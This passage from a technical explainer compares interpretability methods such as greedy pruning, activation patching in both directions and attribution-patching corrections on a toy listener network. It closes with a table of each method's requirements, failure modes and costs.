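Suppose we prune the listener greedily, testing one unit at a time by setting it to zero and scoring only message trials. Going from $h_1$ to $h_5$, the search keeps only $h_2$ and $h_4$. In the opposite order it keeps $h_1$ instead of $h_2$, so neither search finds both. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, demonstrated the same failure of their method, ACDC, on a tiny transformer with an OR gate.

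Either result correctly answers the question of which units are enough. Of the 32 possible sets of intact units, six give perfect accuracy on both kinds of trial, and two of those six have only three units. Méloux and colleagues found similar ambiguity when they started from an algorithm instead of a circuit. There were 159 perfect ways to match two candidate algorithms to the activity of one small network.

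We can also replace each removed unit with its value under the opposite message instead of zero. If we do this and test both messages, pruning keeps only the dedicated pair, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The circuit of $h_2$ and $h_4$, which scored 100 percent on message trials with the other units at zero, scores only 50 percent with this replacement. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that published methods of testing circuits are also highly sensitive to such choices.

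Replacing a message with zeros sometimes works better than replacing it with the opposite message. Conmy and colleagues recovered the circuits of two compiled transformers perfectly with zeros but did poorly with activations from other inputs. But in a small language model that completes Python documentation, zeros gave the worse circuit. It had 177 edges and a divergence of 3.35 from the full model, compared with 98 edges and 0.67 for activations from altered inputs.

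Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, recommend combining both directions of patching. In their toy OR gate, when they patched from the altered input into the original, greedy search and learned masks kept one of the gate's two inputs, and a gradient method found neither. When they patched in the other direction, all three methods found both. In GPT-2 small, removing the circuits found by the combined approach did more damage than removing circuits of equal size from one-directional searches, which suggests that the combined circuits included more of the backups. In the task of naming an object's recipient, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function. The combined circuits were no better at reproducing the model's behaviour, so a test of faithfulness alone would not have revealed the difference.

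### Requirements, errors and costs

According to *AtP* (2024), gradient estimates of patching can miss important components when attention is so strongly focused that its gradient is nearly zero, or when positive and negative effects cancel out. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects only the estimates that a diagnostic score flags as unreliable. In three language models, correcting the estimates for 7 to 19 percent of the components lowered the median error by 10 to 30 percent. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead patches a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the others. Neither approach would reveal $h_1$ when the message is 1, because the exact effect of patching it alone is 0.

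The table compares the methods. Costs are for each situation or pair of inputs, unless the cell gives another basis.

| Method | What it needs | What a positive result supports | What can fool it | Cost in a large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the message | Control of the channel | The listener uses the message | A replacement that disrupts the listener | One run per alternative message |
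| Probe | Recorded activations and labels | The activity carries the content | Unused copies, such as $h_5$ | One recording of the data, then training a small classifier |
| Clustering by weights | The trained weights | These units are candidates for a module | Unused units, and connections that carry no signal | No runs, but a large graph to divide |
| Clustering by activity | Activations on varied inputs | These units respond alike | Unused copies; constant units drop out | One recording of the data; comparisons grow with the square of the number of units |
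| Single lesions | A message task and a matched control task | The agent needs the unit, and for which task | Backups, such as $h_1$ and $h_2$; abnormal replacement values | One run per unit |
| Group lesions and Shapley values | The same tasks, and groups or orders to test | The group is necessary, or the unit contributes | Groups left untested; unused units inside a group | Doubles with each extra unit if exhaustive, so researchers sample |
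| Subspace search | Labels, training data and new test episodes | A direction carries the content, and lesions show whether the agent needs it | Unused directions and overly flexible maps | Training a map for each layer or time step |
| Activation patching | Two inputs that differ only in the message | The component transmits the difference | Backups, depending on direction; constant units, such as $h_4$ | One run per component |
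| Gradient estimates of patching | The same inputs, and gradients | The component deserves an exact test | Flat gradients and effects that cancel | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components |
| Greedy pruning | A replacement value and a threshold | The remaining parts are enough | Backups, search order and the replacement value | One run per connection, in sequence |
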